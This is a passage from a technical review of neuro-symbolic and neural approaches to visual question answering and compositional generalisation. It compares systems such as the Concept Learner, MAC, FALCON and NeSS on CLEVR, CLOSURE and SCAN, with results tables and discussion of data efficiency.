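| System | Accuracy with all the data (%) | Accuracy with 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MAC | 98.9 | 67.3 |
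| MAC-Mask | 98.7 | 68.4 |
| MAC-Object | 79.5 | 51.2 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 54.2 |
| TbD-Mask | 99.0 | 55.0 |
| TbD-Object | 84.1 | 52.6 |

The Concept Learner's accuracy fell by 0.3 points, while MAC's fell by more than 30. Always giving the most common answer for the type of question, without using the picture, scores about 42%, so TbD had learned rather little from its tenth of the training data.

Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the Concept Learner's fixed operations. MAC and TbD must learn from the data how to carry out steps such as counting, as well as learning the concepts and how to interpret the questions. TbD's result fits this explanation, because TbD uses explicit programs but still did worse than MAC, which has none. Having a program was therefore not enough to reduce the amount of data needed. But the Concept Learner had two advantages over TbD, since its operations worked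 from the start and the objects were already picked out, and the table doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

### Why the lead is sometimes 14 points and sometimes 30

In their 2025 overview, Mao and colleagues write that the Concept Learner, trained on 10% of CLEVR, beats all baselines by 14%. The 2019 table implies a lead of 30.5 points over the best rival, MAC-Mask, and 31.6 over MAC itself. The Concept Learner's score is 98.9% in both places, but MAC's is 67.3% in the table and 85.5% in the overview's chart. (The exact difference in the chart is 13.4 points.)

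The higher figure matches the one in MAC's original paper. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, trained MAC on 70,000 questions drawn at random from CLEVR's 700,000 and got 85.5% on average. They used a tenth of the questions, whereas the 2019 comparison used a tenth of the pictures. CLEVR has ten questions for each training picture, so the chance that a random draw misses all ten and leaves the picture out is 0.9^10, or 35%. MAC was therefore trained on about 45,600 different pictures in the original test. The 2019 comparison used about the same number of questions but only 7,000 pictures.

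This probably accounts for most of the 18 points between the two MAC scores, since a network that is still learning to recognise cylinders should gain more from a new picture than from a tenth question about an old one. Tuning and training time may also have contributed, and Mao and colleagues do not report how they tuned MAC. The 30-point figure is better evidence about learning from few pictures, because the 14-point figure compares a Concept Learner that saw 5,000 pictures with a MAC that saw about nine times as many.

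Hudson and Manning's experiments also show how much a comparison depends on which network is chosen as the rival. On their 10% sample, the three earlier systems they tested scored between 49.0% and 54.9%, and MAC, which has no symbolic part, led them by about 30 points. With 25% of the questions, MAC scored 94.3% and the others between 50% and 77%. Much of MAC's lead came from details of its structure. MAC records which step it is on separately from what it has found, and merging the two records lowered accuracy on the 10% sample by 20.2 points. Two smaller design choices accounted for 19.8 and 11.1 points. If changes like these can move a network's low-data score so far, MAC's 67.3% is a poor guide to what end-to-end networks in general can do with 7,000 pictures.

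### What people supplied

The Concept Learner needed no labelled programs and no labelled attributes, but it had a good deal of other help.

| Help | What the system did not have to work out from answers |
|---|---|
| 4,000 generated pictures with a box around each object | where the objects are |
| Image features pretrained on ImageNet | basic visual patterns |
| A list of attributes | that colour, shape, material and size are different things |
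| Hand-coded rules for concept words | which words name concepts, and of what type |
| 13 operations and a programmed executor | how to filter, relate, compare and count |
| Lessons sorted by the depth of each question's true program | which questions to learn from first |
| An added question template | what "left" and "behind" mean apart from other concepts |
| 20 generated questions per picture | – |

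Apart from the answers to the questions, the boxes are the largest set of labels on CLEVR pictures. Each picture contains three to ten objects, so 4,000 pictures would have between 12,000 and 40,000 boxes. Adding these to the 5,000 pictures used for questions gives 9,000, or 13% of the size of the training set instead of 7%. The Concept Learner also used twenty questions for each of the 5,000 pictures, or 100,000 in total, which is more than the 70,000 in Hudson and Manning's sample. Five of the twenty belonged to the first lesson, with programs of depth 3, and five to the second, with programs of depth less than 5, while full CLEVR questions go up to depth 9. Even with the extra 4,000 pictures counted, the Concept Learner used far fewer pictures than its rivals needed for a similar score.

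Removing the ImageNet pretraining made little difference. Accuracy on questions fell from 98.9% to 98.2%, and accuracy on shapes from 98.7% to 97.5%. Without the lessons, however, training failed. Mao and colleagues did not test the system without the boxes, but others later built a version that does not need them.

Bergen, Bahdanau and O'Donnell (2021), in *Jointly Learning Truth-Conditional Denotations and Groundings using Parallel Attention*, call the pretrained detector an important limitation. Their replacement first estimates which parts of a picture are foreground. It then places an attention map, a set of weights over the picture, at each of the strongest points and adjusts the maps together, based partly on the areas the other maps already cover. The system is trained only on whether its final answers are right. The basic version scored 98.9% on CLEVR and a variant scored 99.4%,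 so the system can work without labelled boxes. However, its accuracy depends on where the maps start, and dropped to 67.9% when they started from random points.

Bergen and colleagues trained a hybrid without boxes on CLEVR's standard training set, kept a curriculum and supplied the correct program for every question. They removed one kind of label but added another, so they did not show that such a hybrid is data-efficient. But their system can learn what counts as an object, whereas an external detector fixes this in advance. In one experiment, they changed the training answers to what they would be if red objects did not exist, and left the pictures unchanged. The system learned to treat red objects as background and correctly answered 90.9% of the questions whose answers had changed.

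The programmed operations are harder to replace. Mao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 overview that much of this line of work depends on a predefined domain-specific language, and that a predefined set of concepts can be too restrictive for many real applications.

### Giving the rivals objects

The "Object" and "Mask" variants in the table were meant to test whether the Concept Learner did better simply because it had a list of objects. MAC-Object and TbD-Object received the same kind of object features as the Concept Learner, in a twelve-place list with zeros in the empty places. Both did worse than the original networks, even with all the training data.

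Lists of objects may still help, despite this result. MAC's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 79.5% on the full dataset, which suggests that the network could not use the list properly. Mao and colleagues give a similar diagnosis. TbD normally finds what is left of an object by using two-dimensional filters to spread its attention across the picture. TbD-Object instead runs one-dimensional filters along the list, although the order of the objects is arbitrary. MAC's attention ignores the order but is badly suited to counting.

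The "Mask" variants kept the whole picture and suppressed attention to every pixel outside the objects. They learned faster than the originals, but with 10% of the data they scored only about a point higher. One mask covers all the objects, so it separates them from the background but not from each other.

Mao and colleagues did not compare the Concept Learner with a rival model built to work with lists of objects, such as the network with attention over objects that other researchers later tested on videos. They also did not run the reverse control, a Concept Learner that has its objects but must learn to count, which would have tested their explanation directly.

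After training on 5,000 pictures, the Concept Learner beat a MAC trained on the full dataset on counting questions (98.2% against 97.2%) but trailed it on questions about existence (98.8% against 99.5%), as one would expect if programmed counting was its main advantage. To test the concepts themselves, the researchers also asked simple questions such as how many red objects a picture contains. The Concept Learner averaged 98.7%, TbD 96.5%, MAC 95.9% and IEP, the older program-writing system with neural modules, 90.6%. This is an imperfect test of concepts, because a system can recognise red and still miscount. However, MAC scored 98.0% when it counted by colour and only 91.4% when it counted by material. Since the counting is the same in both cases, MAC must have been worse at recognising materials. The Concept Learner scored 98.7% when it counted by material.

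### Swapped colours

CLEVR's test in which cubes and cylinders swap palettes is called CoGenT, short for Compositional Generalization Test. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for systems that combine images and language, many networks developed after 2016 had nearly perfect scores on ordinary CLEVR but still lost a lot of accuracy when the colours changed.

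The Concept Learner scored 98.8% with the original palettes and 98.9% with the swapped ones, but this result depended on attribute operators that Mao and colleagues had trained beforehand and kept frozen. The system learned only its concept embeddings and its parser from the restricted pictures. When it learned everything from those pictures, it used colour to identify shape and generalised poorly, as the end-to-end networks had.

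CoGenT is designed to test whether a system can separate colour from shape, and the attribute operators are the part that does this. Mao and colleagues do not specify which pictures they trained the operators on. To learn the separation, the operators presumably needed pictures in which colour and shape vary independently, which would include the combinations that the test is supposed to hold back. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that once a system can tell colour from shape, it can learn "red" from cylinders and apply it to cubes. The hybrid design did not learn to tell colour from shape using only the restricted pictures.

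Additional training helps end-to-end networks too. *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (Marois, 2018) reports a 15-point gain from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on new data. According to the 2025 survey, more supervision with programs, training goals that separate attributes, and extra training examples reduce the failures but don't remove them.

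### Larger scenes and longer questions

In another test of abstraction, Mao and colleagues trained systems only on pictures with fewer than six objects and questions with programs of depth less than five. They then tested the systems on pictures with more objects, on questions with deeper programs, and on both together.

| System | Small scenes, short questions (%) | Small scenes, all questions (%) | All scenes, short questions (%) | All scenes, all questions (%) |
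|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| TbD | 98.8 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| IEP | 96.1 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| MAC | 97.3 | – | 92.9 | – |

The comparison between the Concept Learner and TbD is the most useful one. Both used parsers pretrained on the full dataset, so both parsers had already seen long questions, and the two systems started from almost the same accuracy. TbD then lost seven points of accuracy, while the Concept Learner lost almost none. TbD's neural operations had learned to work on small scenes and in short chains, while a programmed filter works the same way whatever the size of the scene or the length of the chain. This is good evidence for Mao and colleagues' view that fixed operations help a system generalise.

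The pretrained parser also limits what we can conclude from the result. Reading a long question is a large part of answering it, and the systems with explicit programs had already learned to read long questions from the full dataset. MAC has no separate parser to pretrain, so it has no scores for the longer questions. The larger scenes may not have been entirely new either, because the detector had learned from generated CLEVR pictures, which normally contain up to ten objects. However, the researchers helped the rival systems by removing questions that require counting more than six objects, since those systems cannot count sets of arbitrary size.

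### Other tasks

Mao and colleagues also reused the learned concepts in a task that requires judging whether a caption, such as "There is a box right of a cylinder", fits a picture. They wrote a small new DSL for captions and trained only a new parser. The Concept Learner scored 97.0%, and an ordinary network for matching pictures and text scored 68.9%. TbD and IEP could handle only the captions that translate into CLEVR-style programs. On those, TbD scored 97.0%, the Concept Learner 96.9% and IEP 95.5%. The Concept Learner was no more accurate than TbD on these captions, but it could be extended to captions that TbD and IEP could not express.

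A test on scenes from the video game Minecraft compared two hybrid systems, the Concept Learner and its predecessor, NS-VQA. The researchers generated 10,000 scenes with twelve kinds of object facing four directions, and added two operations to the DSL, one of them for superlatives such as "closest". The Concept Learner scored 93.3%. NS-VQA scored 87.7% despite having more supervision, in the form of labels for the objects and programs for the questions. Objects in Minecraft often hide one another, so the detector's boxes were inaccurate, and NS-VQA's training procedure sometimes attached the wrong label to a box. The Concept Learner used no such labels. The test did not include an end-to-end network, so it cannot show how a network alone would have performed.

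### Adding a new concept

Mao and colleagues next tested whether a system that knows seven colours can quickly learn an eighth. They trained the Concept Learner, IEP and TbD on pictures without purple objects, then on 100 pictures that each contained at least one, and tested them on other pictures containing purple objects. The Concept Learner scored 93.9%, IEP 89.3% and TbD 87.8%.

A lead of five or six points is small compared with the 30-point lead in the first experiment, and it is hard to interpret. Questions about a picture with a purple object can be about other objects, and the researchers don't report separate scores for questions about purple or any scores from before the extra training. All three systems also had parsers pretrained on full CLEVR, so the word "purple" was not new to them.

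Mei, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *FALCON*, went much further and taught a system new concepts from a single example. FALCON keeps the Concept Learner's executor but represents a concept as a box in a space with many dimensions, and an object as a tiny box, practically a point. The probability that an object is red is the share of the object's box that lies inside the box for "red":

Pr[red | object] = volume(red ∩ object) / volume(object)

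One box can also lie inside another. If the white-eyed vireo is a kind of vireo, its box belongs inside the box for vireos.

To learn a new word, FALCON gets a picture and a sentence such as "the object left of the yellow cube is red". The executor uses the concepts it already has to find the object left of the yellow cube. Further sentences, such as "red is a kind of color", may relate the new word to known ones, and a pretrained parser turns them into explicit relations. FALCON then draws several random boxes as first guesses. One neural network adjusts each guess to fit the related concepts, a second adjusts it to fit the example, and the system keeps the box that best fits the example. Both networks are trained beforehand by repeating this procedure on many other concepts.

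Mei and colleagues tested new concepts from CLEVR and from a collection of 12,000 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. MAC received the example and the sentences along with each question.

| Test | FALCON, example only (%) | FALCON, with sentences (%) | MAC, example only (%) | MAC, with sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.37 | 81.33 | 73.55 | 73.88 |
| CLEVR | 68.47 | 88.40 | 61.81 | 62.05 |

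The CLEVR row contains some of the best evidence that an explicit symbolic part helps. A picture of a single red metal cube does not show whether a new word refers to the cube's colour, material or shape. Adding a sentence that identifies the kind of concept raised FALCON's accuracy by 20 points and MAC's by only 0.2. Mei and colleagues also built a hybrid that used FALCON's executor but processed the extra sentences with an ordinary language network, and its accuracy rose by only 4.5 points. So the benefit came from storing the sentence as a relation between concepts.

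The researchers then made the examples deliberately misleading. Every object that illustrated the new concept also shared a second unknown concept. For example, a new colour might appear only on one unfamiliar shape. A single extra sentence could show which concept was meant, which no number of these examples could do alone. With the extra sentences, FALCON still scored 88.29%, against 61.93% for MAC.

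On the birds, whether FALCON beat the end-to-end network MAC depended on how FALCON represented concepts. When Mei and colleagues replaced the boxes with the cosine similarity that the original Concept Learner uses, and kept the same executor, FALCON's accuracy with sentences fell from 81.33% to 68.44%, below MAC's 73.88%.

Learning from "one example" also depends on much earlier learning. FALCON had already learned 211 bird concepts, including families and other groups, before it was tested on the new species. When it had learned only 130, accuracy fell to 76.32%. The extra sentences came from a bird taxonomy compiled by experts, and the first few helped most. A quarter of the related concepts raised accuracy from 76.37% to 80.20%, and the remaining three quarters added about one point.

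### Reading the traces

The evidence for interpretability consists mainly of execution traces that Mao and colleagues print for individual questions. One trace is for a question about the shape of a small blue object to the right of a small red matte object. It shows the red object, then the objects to its right, then the blue one among them, and finally the answer "cube" with a probability of 0.85.

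The use of a trace is clearer when the system fails a question. The system had to name the colour of the big box left of the blue metal cylinder, but it stopped at the first step because it found no blue metal cylinder. The picture did contain one, but the system had described it as a small blue rubber cylinder, getting only the material wrong. A person can find this error in seconds and see which concept needs more training. Why the system mistook metal for rubber remains unknown, because that happened inside the neural network.

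MAC provides something similar, with maps that show where its attention goes. Hudson and Manning give an example in which the attention moves from a green ball to a red cylinder on the ball's left and then to a yellow cylinder, as the question requires. Such a map shows which object the network attended to but not what it identified the object as. If MAC had confused metal with rubber, its attention could still have been on the correct cylinder, and the map would not have revealed the mistake.

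Selected examples cannot show how often traces help, and Mao and colleagues did not test whether people could use them to predict or correct the system's answers. They did check the system's symbols against the correct labels, which is the next best evidence. The Concept Learner classified about 99% of colours, shapes, materials and sizes correctly on CLEVR. It did less well on spatial relations, because CLEVR's questions do not ask about them directly. So when a CLEVR trace picks out objects by an attribute, such as the colour red, those objects usually have that attribute.

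### Photographs

Mao and colleagues tested the Concept Learner on photographs using VQS, a set of questions about everyday scenes for which people had marked the regions needed to answer. The systems trained on 63,509 pictures and chose among 18 possible answers to each question. The Concept Learner reached 44.3%, compared with 43.9% for a simple network that scores each possible answer, and 46.2% for MAC.

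The hybrid thus lost its advantage on photographs, even though it had more help than on CLEVR. An existing grammar parser produced the programs, so the system did not learn to write them, and the concept embeddings started from word representations that already contained information about meaning. The researchers report no test with a tenth of these photographs, so they have shown the large gain in data efficiency only on CLEVR.

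Later work found similar difficulties on GQA, another collection of questions about photographs. In *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (2021), the Concept Learner scored 47.01% after the minimum changes needed to run it on GQA. The original design compares only the direction of concept embeddings, not their length, and the adapted system averaged the results of different operations. Calibrating how it combined operations raised accuracy to 51.30%, and also changing how it treated concepts raised it to 56.13%. So the parts of the design that worked almost perfectly on CLEVR lowered accuracy on photographs by about nine points. FALCON's large lead also shrank on GQA. With the extra sentences, it scored 55.96% on new concepts, compared with 54.99% for MAC.

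In one trace from VQS, the Concept Learner answered a question about a cake correctly even though it had picked out a dish. This counts as a success when only answers are scored. The mistake is visible in the trace, but Mao and colleagues do not report how many of the other correct answers on VQS came from the wrong object.

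## New combinations of familiar words: the CLOSURE and SCAN tests

Mao and colleagues' test on longer questions did not show whether a learned parser can handle a kind of question absent from its training data, because the Concept Learner's parser had learned from the full dataset. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) tested this in *CLOSURE*, using NS-VQA (the Concept Learner's predecessor) and several rival models. CLOSURE keeps CLEVR's pictures and vocabulary but combines the words in new ways, unlike CoGenT, which changes the pictures and keeps the questions.

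### Seven kinds of new question

CLEVR's question templates nest spatial phrases such as "left of the sphere", use them in comparisons and join them with "and" or "or". They never do this with phrases such as "the same size as the sphere", which Bahdanau and colleagues call matching expressions. The researchers replaced spatial phrases in the templates with matching expressions to create seven sets of questions that CLEVR's own generator cannot produce, each with 3,600 test questions. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

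| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial phrase inside a matching one | Is there a cube the same colour as the thing left of the sphere? |
| Matching phrase inside a spatial one | Is there a sphere in front of the thing that matches the cube in size? |
| Comparison with a simple phrase | Another cube is the same size as the red cube; is it the same colour as the ball? |
| Comparison with a spatial phrase | Another cube is the same size as the red cube; is it the same colour as the thing left of the ball? |
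| "Or" with a simple phrase | How many things are spheres or cubes the same size as the red thing? |
| "Or" with a spatial phrase | How many things are left of the ball or the same size as the red cube? |
| "And" with a spatial phrase | What colour is the thing left of the cylinder and the same size as the cube? |

Anyone who knows what "same size as" and "or" mean can answer such questions without further teaching. For comparison, Bahdanau and colleagues also measured each system's accuracy on the most similar questions in CLEVR.

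### An exact executor and an unreliable parser

The table gives accuracy on the new questions after training on CLEVR alone. The last two columns are for neural modules that received the correct program for every test question.

| Set | NS-VQA (%) | MAC (%) | Tensor modules, true programs (%) | Vector modules, true programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial inside matching | 98.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
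| Matching inside spatial | 97.3 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| Comparison, simple | 96.1 | 65.3 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| Comparison, spatial | 95.4 | 66.2 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| "Or", simple | 69.5 | 75.2 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| "Or", spatial | 50.4 | 70.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |
| "And", spatial | 33.3 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 86.3 |

NS-VQA did well on four sets and badly on the three with "and" or "or". The fault must lie in its parser, because the executor is exact and the parser was the only part trained in this experiment. A shortage of labels cannot explain the failure, because Bahdanau and colleagues trained the parser on the correct programs for all 700,000 CLEVR questions, whereas Yi and colleagues had used the programs for 270.

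NS-VQA's results also varied greatly between training runs. The standard deviation was 28 and 27 points on the two "or" sets and 18 on the "and" set. Training on CLEVR's questions apparently does not determine how a parser will read the new ones, so only some runs produce a parser that reads them correctly.

Averaged over the seven sets, NS-VQA scored 77% and the end-to-end network MAC 74%. They failed in different places: MAC lost most on comparisons and did better on "and" and "or". *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (2024) describes a newer end-to-end network that runs several reasoning steps in parallel and learns without programs or boxes. It reached 83.1% on the "and" set, far above both NS-VQA and MAC, but only about 62% on the comparisons, and its average was 76%. On this test, the hybrid NS-VQA, with 700,000 labelled programs and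 an exact executor, had almost no overall advantage over networks that had neither.

### Neural modules that do not recombine

Neural module networks also follow a program, but use a separate trained network for each operation. These modules are designed to be recombined freely, so this design ought to do well on CLOSURE.

An older version did not, even with the correct programs. Its modules pass each other tensors, three-dimensional blocks of numbers covering every location in the picture, and their accuracy fell to between 45% and 65% on the three sets with "and" or "or". Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules were passing on too much information. Presumably a module learns to depend on details in the output of its usual neighbours, and those details are missing in a new arrangement. Their own modules pass on only a vector, a single short list of numbers, and process the picture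 again at each step. These reached 86% to 92% on the same three sets. Further experiments suggested that the most important change was max pooling, a step that keeps only the highest value of each feature across the picture.

When a learned parser replaced the true programs, the vector modules fell back to 64.9%, 47.4% and 32.5% on the three sets, almost the same as NS-VQA, because better modules cannot make up for a wrong program. Vani, Schwarzer and Lu (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, similarly found that module networks need correct programs to generalise in practice, and that programs with the right structure do not arise automatically when a system learns programs and modules together. Their remedy, which borrows from a theory of how human languages became compositional, is to have new learners repeatedly learn from the programs of earlier ones. This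 favours programs with a regular structure, and it improved results on CLOSURE.

Dividing a system into modules does seem to help when the program is right. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) built modules from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The resulting networks beat ordinary transformers by more than 30% on new combinations of sub-tasks. The gain depended both on arranging the modules according to the question and on having each module specialise in one sub-task.

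### Learning from 252 new questions

Bahdanau and colleagues then added 36 questions from each of the seven sets, 252 in all, to the CLEVR training data and repeated each one 300 times. When NS-VQA was also given the programs for these questions, it reached 100% on every set. With only the answers, it still reached at least 99.5% on six sets. MAC improved to between 81% and 99%, but on six sets it remained 5 to 20 points below its accuracy on similar CLEVR questions. NS-VQA therefore learned more than MAC from the same few examples on six of the seven sets.

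The order was reversed on the "and" set, where NS-VQA stayed at 51.2% without programs while MAC reached 93.0%. With REINFORCE, the parser can learn only from programs it samples. Bahdanau and colleagues found that it gave the correct programs for these questions such low probabilities that it never sampled them.

Such a search can have very little chance of success. The 36 questions, repeated 300 times, give 10,800 draws if the parser draws one program each time. If the correct program's probability were, for example, one in a million, the chance of drawing it even once would be about 1%. MAC avoids this problem because it makes no all-or-nothing choices, and every wrong answer changes its weights a little in a useful direction. The Concept Learner's exhaustive search would at least include the correct program.

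Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, avoided the search. Their system computes a meaning for every run of consecutive words in a question, and the probability that those words refer to each object in the picture, working from single words up to the whole question. To interpret "left of the red cube", for example, it considers every way of splitting the phrase in two, combines the two parts of each split, and averages the results, giving more weight to more plausible splits. It can combine two parts in four ways: keep only one of them, take the objects that both refer to, take the objects that either refers to, or apply a learned visual operation. The whole computation is differentiable, so the system can learn from final answers alone.

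Bogin and colleagues' system scored 96.1% on CLOSURE without any training on the new questions. That was 24 points above strong end-to-end networks and 19 above systems that had learned from correct programs or relied on knowledge of the domain. The system did have a good deal of built-in knowledge, since it starts from a list of objects and its designers supplied the tree structure and the operations for "and" and "or". But they did not supply a DSL for CLEVR or any labelled programs. They attribute the gain to a restriction that prevents shortcuts, which is that the system has no access to the rest of the question while it interprets a phrase. The vector modules probably benefit from a similar restriction.

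### SCAN, the same problem without pictures

NS-VQA's parser is a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads one string of symbols and writes another. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) had already shown how such networks fail on new combinations. Its dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct translation into a sequence of actions.

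| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| walk opposite left after jump | JUMP LTURN LTURN WALK |

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which take in a command one word at a time. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the version that did best overall translated 99.7% of the new commands correctly. It still scored about 93% when trained on just 4% of the commands.

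The network did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. In one test, it trained on every command that needs up to 22 actions and then had to carry out commands that need 24 to 48. It got 13.8% right, and 23.6% when the researchers told it how long each answer should be. In another test, "jump" appeared in training only as a command on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in all their combinations. The network then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and got 0.08% right.

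The network scored 90.0% on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", because it had seen the action LTURN in many contexts. LTURN also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the network had seen JUMP in only one context. Its internal representations reflect this difference. On a scale where 1 means that two commands have the same representation, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to it.

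Even the success with "turn left" did not come from a rule. One trained network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Adding combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy only gradually, to 38.3% with eight commands and 88.4% with 32. A learner with the rule that "x twice" means doing x two times would not need these extra examples.

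The fairness of the "jump" test is open to dispute. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

 

Lake and Baroni concede that a network may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. People assume that a new verb will behave like the verbs they know, but nothing in the training data rules out a "jump" that combines differently. A system needs this assumption to pass the test, and the successful systems differ mainly in where they get it.

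### A hybrid solution: a network that operates a stack machine

*Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes a hybrid called NeSS that scores 100% on every SCAN test. Its symbolic part is a stack machine, which can set one piece of work aside, finish another and then return to the first. The machine's seven operations read the next word, turn words into output symbols, open and close a level of the stack, join finished pieces in two ways, and end the run. For "walk twice", the neural network makes the machine turn "walk" into WALK and then join that piece to itself.

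At each step, the network's only inputs are the next word, the top two levels of the stack and the pieces in memory. The system can therefore cope with longer commands, because they add more steps of a familiar kind without making the decision at any step harder.

The machine's design does not prevent the network from reading the whole command and writing out the whole answer in one operation, as an end-to-end network would. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues trained the system on short examples first. For each example, they searched for a sequence of operations that gave the right output, preferring sequences that built the output from smaller pieces. As with the Concept Learner, nobody had to label the steps.

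The assumption about "jump" comes from a rule for grouping words. If two commands need the same sequence of operations and differ only in what the operations are applied to, the system learns to put the corresponding words in one category. The one-word commands "jump" and "walk" need the same operations, so the two words go in the same category, and what the system has learned about "walk twice" also applies to "jump twice".

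Without the categories, accuracy on longer commands was 100% in two training runs and about 20% in the other three. A typical error was in "jump around right thrice", which means doing "jump around right" three times. The faulty runs applied "thrice" to "right" first and produced 16 actions instead of 24. The training set had no similar commands with "jump" or "walk" because they were too long. Once the system had grouped "thrice" with "twice", it applied both at the same point.

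The table compares NeSS with other systems. The equivariant network has no symbolic part, but it has a built-in symmetry between words that play the same role. The rule synthesiser, another hybrid, generates whole grammars and keeps one that fits the examples. The next part covers the meta-learned transformer.

| System | "Jump" (%) | "Around right" (%) | Longer outputs (%) | Help beyond the SCAN examples |
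|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.08 | – | 13.8 | none |
| Equivariant network | 99.1 | 92.0 | 15.9 | a symmetry between similar words |
| Rule synthesiser with search | 100 | 100 | 100 | practice on grammars close to SCAN's |
| NeSS | 100 | 100 | 100 | seven operations, a rule for grouping words, ordered lessons |
| Meta-learned transformer | 99.78 | 99.96 | 0 | practice with exchanged word meanings |

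So a network without a symbolic part can handle "jump" if it has the right symmetry, but in this comparison only the two hybrids could handle longer outputs. A stack alone was not enough, since a recurrent network that had to learn to use a differentiable stack scored 17.0% on longer outputs and 0% on "jump".

NeSS needed less knowledge of SCAN than the rule synthesiser, whose grammars had to resemble SCAN's in the number and form of their rules, so Chen and colleagues could use it on other tasks. It learned a small artificial language from 14 examples and answered every test item correctly. People had averaged 84.3% on the same task, and an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network 2.5%. NeSS also learned to parse a simple programming language from examples about ten symbols long and made no mistakes on inputs of 5,000 symbols, while the networks without a symbolic machine got none of those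 right. These are strong results on abstraction, but mostly for languages with exact rules. Chen and colleagues point out that the main difficulty with ordinary language data is ambiguity and noise, which these tests largely leave out.

### A neural solution: practice at learning new words

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the systematic compositionality of human thought. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, answered them by training a standard transformer through meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Ordinary training uses one fixed language, but here the words have new meanings in each training episode. The network gets some examples that show the meanings and must then carry out a new command. Since memorised meanings are useless in the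 next episode, it has to learn how to work out a word's meaning from examples and combine it with others.

For SCAN, the researchers made the episodes by exchanging the meanings of words of the same type. A transformer trained on these episodes, with no rules or symbolic machinery, had an error rate of 0.22% on "jump" commands, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. However, exchanging the meanings builds into the training data the assumption that "jump" is the same type of word as "walk", which was withheld in the original test. NeSS gets the same assumption from a rule for grouping words.

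Even after practice, the network's error rate was 100% on commands with longer outputs. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle tasks that don't. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) goes further and argues that neural networks, including this one, still lack human-like systematicity.

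People are not perfectly systematic either, so a strict rule system can be too consistent to model them well. Lake and Baroni taught 25 people an artificial language from 14 examples and found that 80.7% of their answers to new commands followed the rules. A transformer with 1.4 million parameters (adjustable weights), trained on 100,000 episodes that included typical human errors, followed the rules in 82.4% of its sampled answers. It also predicted people's answers better than a symbolic model that knew the correct grammar and made random errors. This advantage disappeared on this task when the symbolic model's errors also followed human tendencies.

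A more recent system combines practice with a stored library of schemas, which are general patterns for handling commands. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that the system scored 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN's examples, with near-perfect scores on every version of the test, including the one with longer outputs. An ordinary transformer that had not learned to apply the schemas gained little from receiving them as extra input. It did worse on new words and only slightly better on length than it did without them.

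### Does scale remove the need for symbolic parts?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that under certain conditions, larger networks and more data can produce compositional generalisation without special training or built-in rules. They built families of artificial tasks in which each task mixes a few elements from a larger stock, so the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of elements in the mix. They then trained plain feedforward networks, which are among the simplest kinds, on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

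Large enough networks trained on enough tasks handled new combinations almost perfectly. On tasks that combined three of 16 elements, they accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held whether the researchers described a task by a list of its elements, a sentence or a set of examples. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so they were not simply memorising.

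Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a general solution need not be large. A network can approximate every task in such a family to within an error ε with a number of neurons on the order of

1/√ε + M

where M is the number of elements in the stock. Memorising every task would take exponentially more. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

The main condition is that every element occurs in training and no group of elements occurs only in isolation from the rest. If a group does, several sets of rules fit the training data equally well, and no learner can tell which is right without a further assumption. SCAN's "jump" test breaks this condition because "jump" occurs only on its own in training. More data of the same kind would therefore not help, but Lake and Baroni had found that a few commands that combine "jump" with other words do.

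*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports similar results for pictures, with accuracy drops of 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. Training on a greater variety of combinations solved the problem, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not. In theory, a network that represents each concept as an independent direction in its feature space can generalise perfectly from two combinations per concept value. The Concept Learner has a similar structure built in, with separate spaces for colour and shape. A network without those spaces needs varied data to learn such a structure.

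A network can also have well-organised representations and still fail on new combinations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds consistent evidence that networks encode information compositionally, and suggests that they may generalise poorly because they develop such representations only for combinations in their training data. For instance, a table of word meanings can have a regular structure and still contain no entry for a new word.

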